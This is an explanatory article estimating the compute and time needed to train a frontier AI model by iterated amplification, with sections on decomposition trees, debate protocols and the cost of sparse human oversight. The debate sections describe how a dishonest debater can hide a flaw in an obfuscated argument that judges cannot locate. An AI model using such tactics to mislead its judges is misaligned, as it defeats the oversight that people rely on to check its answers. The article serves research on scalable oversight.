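# The compute and time needed to train a frontier AI model by iterated amplification

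## What amplification is and which costs are being compared

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI models on tasks that people can neither do well nor judge reliably. In ordinary training, somebody supplies the right answers or scores each attempt. In iterated amplification, a person does this with the help of several copies of the model being trained. This team is slower than a single copy but, if all goes well, gives better answers. The model learns to produce the team's answers on its own, and the person then repeats the process with copies of the improved model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described this form of the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) and tested it on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph.

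No one has trained a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) by amplification alone, so the compute and time it would need at that scale can only be estimated. The natural baseline is how developers build such models now. They start with one large pretraining run, in which the model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Amplification's *overhead* is the extra training compute it needs, as a fraction of the baseline's compute.

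### One round, with two transit plans

Christiano and colleagues use the example of a city choosing between two designs for a public transit system because the usual sources of training data fail for this kind of decision. A model trained to copy human judgements reproduces their faults, and training on how transit systems turn out means waiting ten years for each new data point.

Under amplification, the planner who gets the question first asks three smaller ones: which design is more useful, which costs more in total, and what could go wrong with each. A separate copy of the current model answers each of them. She then reads the answers and decides, which takes some value judgement because no fact about buses settles how much risk is worth accepting for a given saving. *Amplification* means making a slower, more capable system by letting a person (or a model) consult copies of the current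 model on parts of a question. One run of the model on one question or subquestion is a *call*, so the planner's decision took three calls plus her own effort.

In the next step, *distillation*, the model trains on the original question paired with the planner's final verdict, along with many other such pairs, until a single call gives roughly the answer that previously took a team. It never has to reproduce the three subquestions. Christiano and colleagues treat the splitting as a training aid and expect the finished model to solve the task in some other way, perhaps by heuristics applied to the whole problem at once.

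A *round* is one amplification step followed by one distillation step. In the second round, the planner again asks a copy about total cost, but that copy has now learned from team answers to similar questions, which split the total into construction, maintenance and disruption. The planner's new verdict therefore rests on two levels of splitting, although the team only ever ran one level at a time. This works only if the training questions include the subquestions as well as the questions people care about, and the extra questions add to the compute and time needed for training.

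Christiano and colleagues reduce the planner's work, which would otherwise seem to take the most resources, by training a second model to imitate her. This model chooses subquestions, combines the answers, and produces most of the training data. (In their experiments, even the person was replaced by a hand-written algorithm.) Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly writes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) that the model can stand in for the person some fixed fraction of the time. Model calls then use most of the resources, so it makes sense to measure the total in compute.

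Rounds are also less distinct in practice than in the transit story. The 2018 experiments ran question-answering and training continuously in parallel, so the model was trained toward a target that kept moving ahead of it. A round in those experiments is therefore just a bookkeeping unit.

The team does not have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues argue that if ten copies working together do 10% better than one copy, the model still has something to learn from. That makes the method easier to get working, but it can require a lot of compute, because small gains mean many rounds and each round involves running ten copies.

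Hubinger distinguishes two versions of the method. In imitative amplification, the model learns to reproduce the team's answers, as in the transit story. In approval-based amplification, the model proposes its own answer and the team scores it, so the second half of the round becomes a form of reinforcement learning. Judging an answer may take the team fewer calls than writing one.

If the splitting went on without limit, the result would be HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Paul Christiano defined it in January 2016 (paulfchristiano, 2018, *Humans Consulting HCH*). In his definition, Hugh has a question-answering machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. This amounts to a tree of people who pass subquestions to further copies of the same arrangement. Imitative amplification aims at HCH but, as Hubinger notes, would reach it only with infinite data, an infinitely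 large model and infinite training time.

Even a small piece of the tree is too big to run directly. A commenter asked Christiano what ten levels could do if each person had one day and ten queries. He guessed that it would be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, though he added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains over a billion person-days of work. Distillation avoids running the whole tree by running one level each round and storing the result in the model.

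### Three places to start

The compute and time that count as extra depend on which model enters the first amplification round. In this section, $P$ is the compute used for pretraining, $R$ is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and $M$ is the compute used for all the amplification rounds together.

The 2018 paper starts from an untrained model. The model's first subanswers are random, so the team is no better than the person alone. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes how people first demonstrate very small tasks for the model to learn, then split slightly larger tasks into pieces it can now handle, and repeat this with larger and larger tasks. Starting from an untrained model means the rounds have to teach it everything, including language, so $M$ is compared with the whole of $P + R$. That was fine for toy problems but looks like a strange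 choice for a frontier model, and Christiano and colleagues expected that on realistic tasks a high-quality language model might be necessary just to imitate the person.

Starting from a pretrained model is more natural today. Both methods then include the same pretraining, so the comparison is only between the amplification rounds and reinforcement learning. The overhead can be negative if the rounds take less compute or time than the reinforcement learning they replace.

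A developer could also amplify a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. Amplification then replaces none of the baseline training, so every FLOP of $M$ is extra. The reason to use that extra compute has to be what the amplified model can do or how far people can trust it.

| Start | Total compute with amplification | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | $M$ | $(M - P - R)/(P + R)$ |
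| Pretrained model | $P + M$ | $(M - R)/(P + R)$ |
| Model after reinforcement learning | $P + R + M$ | $M/(P + R)$ |

An overhead figure means little without its starting point. In an invented example, pretraining takes 80 units of compute, reinforcement learning takes 20 and the amplification rounds take 30. If the rounds start from the pretrained model and replace reinforcement learning, the total rises from 100 units to 110, an overhead of 10%. If they start after reinforcement learning, the total is 130, an overhead of 30%. If amplification started from an untrained model, an overhead of 10% would mean that all of the model's training had to fit into 110 units.

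There is some evidence about which half of a round will use more compute. According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's outputs recovers most or all of the stronger model's performance, and takes far less compute than the reinforcement learning that produced the skill. Even for skills learned in pretraining, imitation takes less compute than the original run. This evidence covers only the distillation half, because Redwood Research assumes the teacher is a single model, whereas amplification's teacher is a team and every call uses compute.

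### What there is to estimate

The first quantity is total training compute, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The second is the number of rounds, which matters separately because it multiplies the compute used per round and because nobody can say in advance how much a round will add. The third is elapsed time, which can't be worked out from the FLOP count alone. The model that answers subquestions in round five can't exist until round four has finished, however many chips are available. But some of the extra work can run alongside the training. The 2018 experiments needed about twice the computation per question of ordinary supervised learning, yet took the same amount of time because a parallel worker generated the data.

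Two rules of thumb turn calls into FLOP:

- Running a model costs about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token.
- Training it costs about 6.

A parameter is one of the model's adjustable numbers, and a token is a word or part of a word. Many large models use only some of their parameters to process each token. These are the active parameters, and the others add no arithmetic for that token.

The 2 arises because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, the standard accounting that *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) follows. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data, gives a derivation of the 6 that holds for any dense layer. For a layer with $n$ parameters, the forward pass takes $2n$ operations per token. Training then works backwards through the layer twice, once to find how the error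 depends on the layer's inputs and once to find how it depends on the parameters. Each of these takes another $2n$ operations, for a total of $6n$.

Reinforcement learning uses both rules, because the model must generate its attempts before it can learn from them. *sGPO* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per parameter to generate each token of a *rollout* (one complete attempt at a task) and 6 to update the model on it. Some methods also run a frozen reference copy of the model over the same tokens, which adds 2, for a total of about 10.

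For a model with 100 billion active parameters, a call of 2,000 tokens takes $2 \times 10^{11} \times 2{,}000 = 4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP. One training pass over the same 2,000 tokens takes $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP, as much as three calls. So if all the texts are equally long, the transit planner's three calls take as much compute as training once on her verdict. Consulting any larger team takes more compute than training on its answer, unless the model trains on each answer several times.

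Both rules leave out part of the work of self-attention, the operation by which each token draws on the others in the text. That part grows with the length of the text. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) gives the forward cost per token as

$$2N + 2\,n_{\text{layer}}\,n_{\text{ctx}}\,d_{\text{attn}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $n_{\text{layer}}$ the number of layers, $n_{\text{ctx}}$ the length of the context in tokens and $d_{\text{attn}}$ the width of the attention layer. The paper drops the second term whenever the model's width is more than a twelfth of the context length. That cut-off is generous. For a layer of the usual proportions (attention as wide as the model, feed-forward part four times as wide), the two terms are equal at exactly that point. With a width of 8,192, attention adds about 8% to an 8,000-token call and roughly doubles the cost of a 100,000-token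 one. Amplification is more exposed to this than it may seem, since whoever combines the subanswers has to read all of them.

### Who could afford it

Hubinger proposed *training competitiveness* as the standard for a tolerable overhead. A method meets it if a team, or group of teams, with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead entirely. He distinguished this from performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system does the jobs that people want advanced AI for. The standard sets no fixed limit on overhead. If amplification stretches training from three months to six, a team with a one-year lead loses a quarter of it, while a team with a two-month lead falls behind.

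Hubinger was moderately hopeful about imitative amplification. He thought it would probably be competitive for highly cognitive work, such as general decision-making, if imitation gives a rich enough signal for a model to learn from few examples. He did not expect it to be competitive for fine motor control. Approval might give a richer signal, because judging is generally easier than producing, but he was not certain of this. He also thought the approach might fail because the safety checks he wanted during training could be very hard to pass. These are judgements about how efficiently a model learns, and he did not support them with a FLOP count.

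In March 2017, Christiano set a goal that the overhead, as a fraction, should shrink towards zero as the underlying algorithms grew stronger, and he sketched a formula for it. The rival approach he had in mind was model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards without building an explicit model of its surroundings.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed the resources needed for Christiano's scheme in an often-cited summary, published as a guest post on his blog (her authorship is confirmed in habryka, 2018, *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*). She thought it reasonable to expect that the finished model would need no more resources to run than a conventional one, since it is just another model, trained in an unusual way. She called the resources and time needed for training a more open question, and said she had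 not explored what would have to be true for training to be practical.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, discussed that passage when a reader asked why descriptions of the method paid so little attention to efficiency. Shah suspected Christiano would say that amplification could plausibly compete with reinforcement learning on a fixed reward function, because the additional human effort might be a small fraction of the total. Shah's own view was that if developers ended up training systems in a completely different way, for example as language models like GPT-2, it was very hard to predict how amplification would compare.

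Developers did use language-model pretraining for the first and largest part of training, then added reinforcement learning. If amplification starts from an untrained model, the comparison is therefore the one Shah found too hard to call. If it starts from a pretrained model, both methods use the same pretraining, and amplification only has to be compared with reinforcement learning, as Christiano originally hoped.

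## Counting the model calls in a decomposition tree

Estimating amplification's compute starts with counting model calls. Repeatedly splitting a question into subquestions produces a *decomposition tree*, with the original question as the root and the unsplit questions as the leaves. Two numbers describe a regular tree: the *branching factor* $b$, the number of subquestions each split produces, and the *depth* $d$, the number of levels below the root.

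### The full tree

The tree has one question at the root, $b$ on the next level, $b^2$ on the level below that, and so on down to $b^d$ leaves. The total is

$$N = 1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d.$$

Multiplying both sides by $b$ gives $bN = b + b^2 + \dots + b^{d+1}$. Subtracting the original line from this one cancels everything except $b^{d+1}$ and the 1, which leaves $(b-1)N = b^{d+1} - 1$, and so

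$$N = \frac{b^{d+1}-1}{b-1}.$$

If every node takes one call, $N$ is also the number of calls. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, a 1,000-token call to a model with 100 billion active parameters requires $2 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP. The call length and parameter count are assumed round numbers, not measurements, and the total compute is proportional to each.

| Depth, with $b = 10$ | Calls for one answer | Compute for one answer (FLOP) |
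|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,111 | $2.2 \times 10^{17}$ |
| 6 | 1,111,111 | $2.2 \times 10^{20}$ |
| 10 | about $1.1 \times 10^{10}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 12 | about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{26}$ |

At depth 12, a single answer costs about as much compute as an entire frontier training run.

The branching factor matters as much as the depth. Christiano and colleagues write out part of the transit example, with 28 questions on four levels and two to four subquestions for each question that splits. A regular three-way tree continued to depth 12 has 797,161 nodes and takes about $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. The ten-way tree of the same depth takes over a million times as much compute, so compute can't be estimated well from depth alone.

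### One level per round

Iterated amplification avoids making this many calls because the team splits each question only once per round, as in the transit example. A single call to the current model replaces the whole subtree below each subquestion. Each round adds one level to the tree that a call can replace, so if nothing is lost between rounds, one call to the model from round 12 is equivalent to the trillion-call tree in the table. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who worked with Christiano on a related method, described the end point on the podcast AXRP (2021) as one model that does the work of a whole HCH tree.

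A training target therefore takes about $b + 1$ calls: one for each subquestion and one for the model that plays the planner. With $b = 10$ that is 11 calls, or $2.2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP. Twelve rounds with 10 million questions in each then cost

$$12 \times 10^7 \times 11 \times 2 \times 10^{14} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

for generating the targets. Training on them costs extra. Still, this pays for 120 million targets at less than one eight-hundredth of the price of one answer from the full depth-12 tree. Going one level deeper multiplies the cost of the full tree by ten, whereas under amplification it adds one more round.

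The count of $b + 1$ assumes that the planner asks all her subquestions at once. In the 2018 experiments she asked them one at a time and saw each answer before choosing the next, so the model that imitated her had to run again after each answer. With ten subquestions, this takes 21 calls instead of 11. The full tree also needs roughly twice as many calls if every planner in it works this way, so the comparison between the two counts hardly changes.

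Christiano and colleagues place their method in a family that includes AlphaZero, the system that taught itself chess and Go. They describe the family as a form of dynamic programming in which neural networks replace lookup tables. Dynamic programming solves each subproblem once and stores the answer for reuse. In one of their toy tasks, the model gets a function that assigns −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six bits, and has to add up the values of all strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, where a star matches either bit. The planner replaces the first star with a 0, then with a 1, asks for both sums and adds them. For a pattern of six stars, the full tree has 127 questions. Answering all 729 possible patterns with separate trees would take 7,463 questions, but storing the answers reduces this to 729.

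Unlike a table, which holds every entry, a network has to give good answers to questions that were not in its training data. In the twelve-round example, the model trains on 120 million questions, but a single depth-12 tree contains over 9,000 times as many. The low compute requirement depends on the model generalising from the small fraction it trains on to the rest.

### Reusing answers and context

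A developer can also literally store answers and reuse them. In the transit tree, the branches on construction costs and maintenance costs both include a search for comparable projects, so one answer might serve for both. In a full tree, reusing an answer avoids the entire subtree below the repeated subquestion. In a hypothetical case where half the subquestions at every node of the ten-way tree have come up before, each node opens five new subtrees instead of ten, and the depth-12 tree shrinks from 1.1 trillion calls to about 305 million, a reduction by a factor of more than 3,600.

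The same cache saves far fewer calls in amplification. It reduces the calls per training target from 11 to 6, less than a factor of two, because distillation has already removed the subtrees of calls that repeated questions would otherwise require. Stored answers also go out of date. The model should answer better after each round, so a developer who keeps last round's answers loses some of that improvement.

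The 127 questions in the six-star tree are all different, so a cache saves no model calls within that tree. It helps only when the model has to answer many patterns for the same function.

Subquestions often concern the same long document, so the model can also save compute by processing the document once and reusing the result. If a shared report makes up 900 of the 1,000 tokens in each call, ten separate calls process 10,000 tokens, while processing the report once and then the ten short questions takes 1,900. This reuse made training about ten times faster in the 2018 experiments. It reduces the compute needed for the calls that amplification does make, so distillation doesn't reduce its benefit the way it reduces the benefit of caching.

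### When the subquestions are too hard to learn

Distillation replaces a subtree with one model call of fixed size. This works if a shortcut for computing the subtree's answer fits into that call and training can find it. Otherwise, the team has to run part of the tree explicitly.

The formula for $N$ also gives the compute needed if training partly fails. Suppose the model learns to stand in for trees of depth 9 and then stops improving. To get answers equivalent to those from a depth-12 tree, the team has to run the top three levels itself, which takes 1,111 calls per answer instead of 11. Answering 10 million questions this way takes $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, more than eight times the compute for all twelve rounds in the example above. If learning stops at depth 6, the team needs 1.1 million calls per answer and $2.2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP for the same questions, which is ten times the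 compute for a single depth-12 answer from the full tree.

This condition was central to a 2018 exchange under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a post by Wei Dai, a regular critic of Christiano's scheme. A corrigible system is, roughly, one that helps its user and keeps the user in control. Dai worried that people can't spell out much of what they know about being helpful, just as a translator can't spell out what makes a translation right. They can use this knowledge only when they look at a whole task, so they can't use it when the task is split into small pieces. A commenter conceded that doing every step corrigibly probably requires a bigger HCH tree for the same performance, but hoped the finished model would need very little of the extra computation.

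The defence of the method in that thread depends on distinguishing the compute needed for the full tree from the difficulty of learning its subtasks. The compute has no limit, and one should generally expect it to be extremely large. Amplification requires that learning the full set of subtasks not be much harder than learning the task itself.

Another commenter offered a counterexample in which the model is given a molecule and asked to predict one of its properties. If the overseer, the person whose decisions guide how tasks are split, knows quantum mechanics, one of the subtasks will be a quantum-mechanical simulation, which looks much harder to learn than predicting the property. If she doesn't, the subtasks include doing science and inventing the theory, which is harder still.

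The point about compute seems right for that way of splitting the question. An exact description of $n$ interacting two-state particles takes $2^n$ numbers in general, which is about $10^{15}$ for 50 particles. A call of $2 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP is too small to write down that many numbers, let alone compute how they change. A network trained on measured properties doesn't have to simulate anything, because it can learn regularities that are good enough for molecules like those in its training data.

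The defender replied that nobody has to do quantum mechanics to make the prediction. The full exponential tree would solve the problem easily, but with distillation steps between the levels, the model can't learn to handle many of the subtrees. Amplification then has to find some other structure that the model can learn, which will sometimes be an opaque rule that happens to predict well. The critic asked why the overseer shouldn't train a separate model on measurements and consult it in the next round. The defender accepted that it might end up looking like that, but he thought there were more natural ways to combine the two.

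So the example shows that a tree may give the right answer and still need more compute than is available for training, though it doesn't show that this is true for chemistry. The defender added that amplification probably has to reproduce or verify most of the thinking that the model does implicitly, since otherwise the overseer can't tell whether an opaque rule is safe. If verifying the rule means working through the simulation, the overseer needs the compute-heavy subtree anyway.

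### Obfuscated arguments

The same problem came up in work on debate, a related method that Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Debate also avoids the full tree, but by following a single path through it. One debater breaks the question into subclaims, the opponent picks the one it disputes, and they repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check. A depth-12 tree then takes twelve steps, provided that the honest debater knows which subclaims to dispute.

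Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this proviso often fails. They ran debates between people on physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the flaw is in a few steps of a very large argument, and the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being flawed.

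Their simplest example is the question of whether RSA-2048, a very large number used as a cryptography challenge, has any prime factors other than itself. A fast test shows that it does. The dishonest debater denies this, picks a number $X$, and claims there is no such factor below $X$ and none above it. At least one of these claims is false. If an honest debater could reliably tell which one, they could factor RSA-2048 by repeating the question on smaller and smaller ranges, but nobody knows a fast way to factor it.

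Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would succeed, since the judge could learn to distrust arguments of that shape. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. To make one, a debater chooses a subclaim that sounds reasonable, is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater defends it and repeats the step for the next subclaim. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support anything. Honest arguments were not easy to tell apart from these. Two that the team had expanded less than halfway already had around 30 nodes each, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to decide correctly.

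If neither debater can point to the flaw, the only option left is to check paths at random. In a ten-way tree of depth 12 with one bad leaf, a random path reaches that leaf once in $10^{12}$ tries on average. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checking to find a flaw, or robust enough that it fails only when it contains many flaws. They describe this as a possible quantitative limitation on both debate and iterated amplification, because arguments that people can trust may have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

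Amplification can run into this problem even when every participant is honest. A planner who wants to know whether a large number is prime might ask each of ten copies of the model whether the smallest factor lies in its tenth of the possible range. None of them can find a factor, so each answers "probably not". If the number is composite, nine are right and one is wrong, but the planner concludes that it is prime. If the copies report their uncertainty properly, she avoids the mistake only because she learns nothing from their answers. As in the quantum-mechanics example, the original question can be answered quickly but its subquestions can't. Splitting the question into the steps of the fast primality test would have worked.

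### Doubly-efficient debate

The original theory of debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't account for the compute at issue here. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, dropped this assumption for the honest debater. They consider a problem that can be solved in $T$ steps, each of which a person could judge. One debater writes out all $T$ steps. The other points to a step that it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

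"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that, for judgements that always come out the same way, the honest debater needs computation on the order of $T \log T$ against an opponent with unlimited computing power, where $T$ is the number of steps in the computation being debated. The number of human judgements stays fixed however large $T$ becomes. In the original debate proposal, the honest debater might have had to simulate an exponential number of steps. The new method reduces this to polynomial work, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

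Human judgements vary, and allowing for this requires the further assumption that the procedure is *$K$-Lipschitz*, meaning that if the chance of a "yes" to any single judgement shifts by at most $\epsilon$, the chance of a "yes" at the end shifts by at most about $K\epsilon$. The honest debater then needs computation on the order of $K^2 T \log T$, and the judge needs on the order of $K^2$ human judgements. If $K$ grows as fast as the square root of $T$, the saving in human judgements disappears. Even if $K$ is constant, the number of judgements can be huge. With the constants in the published protocol, settling a disputed judgement at $K = 1$ takes about 20 million samples of human opinion, though those constants were chosen to make the proof work and a practical version would use others.

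For amplification, the bigger obstacle is $T$ itself. The debaters must be able to write out the entire argument in steps that people could check, and to predict accurately how people would judge each step. If that argument is the full depth-12 tree, $T$ is about a trillion calls, and writing it out takes the $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP that distillation was supposed to avoid. The theorem limits the debaters' work relative to the length of the argument, but it doesn't shorten the argument.

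*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a related post, considers a model that knows a shortcut people can't judge directly. Suppose the model solves a problem in $t$ steps of its own, each of which expands into $t$ steps that people can check. The complete human-checkable argument has $t^2$ steps. If the debaters first agree on which of the model's steps to dispute, and then expand only that one, they write out just $2t$ steps. With $k$ levels, they write out about $kt$ steps instead of $t^k$. For $t = 1{,}000$ and $k = 4$, that is 4,000 steps instead of a trillion.

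This would be the same kind of saving that amplification aims for, but obfuscated arguments undo it. The dishonest debater can make claims about all $t$ steps when neither side knows the answer to any of them, and make exactly one of the claims false. The opponent can't tell which step to dispute and has to expand them all, which brings the total back to $t^2$. The post suggests a countermeasure in which the opponent sets a similar problem whose solution it already knows. In the factoring case, it multiplies two primes of its own choosing and asks a fresh copy of the first debater to find a factor. If the copy can't, this shows that the debater was bluffing. But the opponent must be able to make solved problems that look just like the real ones, and for some problems, including certain puzzles built from cryptographic hash functions, making a solved example is as hard as solving one.

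A debate protocol can also reduce the judge's work without reducing the debaters' work. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. For a problem that a circuit of $s$ logic gates can solve, the judge reads at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, or about 43 for a circuit with a trillion gates. However, one debater first has to write down the output of every gate. The theorem allows both debaters unlimited computing power, so it limits the human time needed for judging but not the compute needed for training.

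### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2025) addresses the obfuscation problem by changing what the honest opponent has to do. The first debater, the prover, splits the question into $q$ subclaims. The second, the estimator, only has to assign each subclaim a probability, and no longer has to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and marks its probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues from that subclaim. The prover earns a reward if the direction is right, which a human judgement decides at the bottom of the tree.

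This removes the advantage of hiding a flaw where nobody can find it. If one of $q$ subclaims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a $1/q$ chance of being false. The prover can't find an estimate that is badly off, so it earns almost nothing.

The drawback is that only some true arguments can win. Suppose that each subanswer has at most a chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong, and that the errors may coincide or fall on different occasions, whichever does the most damage. A split is *$\rho$-stable* if the answer built from the subanswers then has at most a chance $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those would have to be mistaken to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. For a chain of ten claims that must all be true, $\rho$ is 10, since any one error makes the answer wrong and the errors may fall on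 different occasions. A July 2026 revision of the paper fixed a mistake in its main theorem that came from how it defined stability.

Under the corrected theorem, if the prover knows the right answer to every subquestion and its splits are stable, telling the truth earns it an expected reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever the estimator does. If the prover lies, some estimator with not too much more computing power can hold the prover's average reward close to zero, whether or not the splits are stable. An unstable argument therefore loses even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this erring on the side of safety. They suggest that developers could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, which tend to be unstable, and use debate for fuzzier claims.

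Stability determines how much training signal there is. In ordinary recursive debate with a randomly chosen path, it takes about $q^d$ debates to find one that exposes the flaw. Here it takes on the order of $\rho^d$ debates to get a useful signal. For a ten-way tree of depth 12 ($q = 10$, $d = 12$), that is about 17 million debates instead of a trillion if $\rho = 4$, but still a trillion if $\rho = 10$.

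Each of these debates can be expensive, though. The bound on its cost is on the order of

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^3}{\eta^2}$$

queries to the prover's strategies, where $n$ is the length of the question and $\eta$ is the extra reward that a lying prover might still collect. With $q = 10$ and $d = 12$, the factor $q\,2^{3q}\,d^3$ is already about $1.9 \times 10^{13}$, which is more than the $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ nodes of the full tree. The formula leaves out constant factors, and the estimator might do much better in practice than the worst case that the proof allows for. But the theorem is about how costs grow as trees get deeper while $q$ stays small and fixed, and it promises no saving for a tree of this size.

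To guarantee that the prover usually answers correctly at equilibrium, where neither side can do much better by changing its strategy, $\eta$ has to shrink in proportion to $1/\rho^{d+1}$. Under the formula, the number of model calls in one debate then grows by a factor of about $\rho^2$ per level, while the number in the full tree grows by a factor of $q$. Even for very deep trees, the debate therefore uses fewer calls only if $\rho$ is below the square root of $q$, or about 3.2 for a ten-way tree. The drug studies, with $\rho = 4$, would not meet this condition. Where splits are stable enough, debate gives a polynomial improvement over writing out the whole argument, but nobody has established how many questions of practical interest have such splits.

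None of this gives a compute bound for amplification. Imitative amplification has no opponent rewarded for exposing a bad subanswer, so the team's mistakes go straight into the training data. A version in which the team scores answers could add such an opponent, but it would then also need compute to train both sides against each other. The theorem also establishes only that a good estimator of limited size exists. The proof constructs that estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, running it would take exponential compute. Ordinary training would have to find the estimator another way, and the theorem doesn't bound the compute needed to do so. The guarantee for honest provers also assumes a prover that can already answer every subquestion correctly, which is the ability that amplification's rounds are supposed to produce.

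## Pricing one round of amplification and distillation

The number of calls a team makes determines the compute needed for one amplified answer. The compute for a whole round also depends on how many of these answers training needs and how many times the model trains on each. In imitative amplification, every training example needs an answer from the team. In approval-based amplification, the model can train against a prediction of the team's judgement, which takes little compute, so the developer runs the team only occasionally. This difference can change the compute needed for a round by a factor of hundreds.

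### Christiano's overhead formula

The formula that Christiano sketched in March 2017 is for the approval-based version, with the team as the *overseer* that scores the model's attempts. The extra cost, as a fraction of what ordinary reinforcement learning costs, is

$$\text{overhead} = s + \varepsilon A,$$

where $s$ is the slowdown from reward learning and robustness, $\varepsilon$ is the number of overseer calls per model call, and $A$ is the cost of an overseer call relative to a model call. This $A$ is the *amplification factor*, the compute the amplified system spends on an answer divided by what the model alone spends.

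Reward learning means training a second model to predict the overseer's scores, so that the team doesn't have to score most attempts. Robustness means behaving well on inputs unlike those in training. It may require adversarial training, in which the developer looks for inputs that make the model misbehave and trains it on those. Both reward learning and robustness require more runs of the model. Christiano hoped that $s$ would shrink as algorithms improved, because the extra work might also make the model better at its job, and because an idea such as deferring to human control might not get harder to learn as the tasks get harder. He called this plausible but far from certain.

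He said he would be happy with values like these:

$$10\% + 0.01\% \times 1{,}000 = 20\%.$$

One model call in 10,000 triggers a call to the overseer, which uses as much compute as 1,000 model calls, so oversight adds 10% to the average compute per model call. These numbers are a target that a developer could easily miss, not measurements. Christiano also mentioned a possible rate of one overseer call per hundred model calls. At that rate, the same overseer would use ten times as much compute as all of the model's own calls. If each overseer call used as much compute as a million model calls, the developer could make only one per ten million model calls to keep oversight at 10%.

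The formula compares the overseer's calls with the model's calls, but reinforcement learning also has to update the model. In total, each attempt takes 8 FLOP per parameter per token, as much as four calls. The 10% for oversight is therefore only 2.5% of the compute that reinforcement learning uses. The allowance for $s$ looks tighter. If a reward model as large as the model itself reads every attempt, that adds 2 FLOP to the 8, or 25%. To stay within 10%, the reward model could be at most 40% as large, and this would leave nothing for adversarial training. (A baseline that already uses a reward model has the same expense, so the comparison is kinder there.)

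The percentage also applies only to the reinforcement-learning stage. In the earlier example with 80 units of pretraining and 20 of reinforcement learning, an extra 20% on reinforcement learning is 4 units, or 4% of the 100-unit baseline. Christiano also listed the overhead of training a sequence of separate models, which depends on the number of rounds.

### How rarely the overseer can be consulted

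Everything in the second term depends on a small $\varepsilon$. Christiano proposed a way to train on the overseer's scores while collecting very few of them. Suppose every attempt has a cheap reward $r$, such as how much money the model earned, and that the overseer would give it the score $a$. The model always receives $r$. On a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of attempts, the developer also runs the overseer and adds the correction

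$$\frac{a-r}{\varepsilon}.$$

Dividing the correction by $\varepsilon$ compensates for its rarity. The average reward is $r + \varepsilon \times (a-r)/\varepsilon = a$, so over many attempts the model trains on the overseer's real judgement $a$, even if the approximate reward $r$ is badly wrong.

The drawback is noise. For a given attempt, the variance of the reward is

$$(a-r)^2\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

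Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the approximate reward is off by 0.1. If the overseer is consulted on 1% of attempts, an average of one attempt in 100 gets a correction of 10 and the rest get none. The correction's standard deviation is then about 1, as large as the whole scale. At 0.01%, the correction is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 10. Training can average out this noise over more attempts, but each attempt uses compute, so below some value of $\varepsilon$ the developer spends more on extra attempts than they save on oversight.

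To reduce how often the overseer is needed, Christiano suggested training a model to predict $a$, the overseer's score, from all the available information, including $r$, and using its prediction in place of $r$. Halving the prediction error lets the developer consult the overseer a quarter as often for the same noise. His rule of thumb was more cautious. It set $\varepsilon$ roughly equal to the predictor's typical error, which keeps a typical correction about as large as the scoring scale. Under that rule, consulting the overseer on 0.01% of attempts, as in his worked example, would require a predictor accurate to 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who tolerates a standard deviation of 1 could manage with an error of 0.01. Even that seems optimistic for scores of a long research report, where two careful people would often disagree by more.

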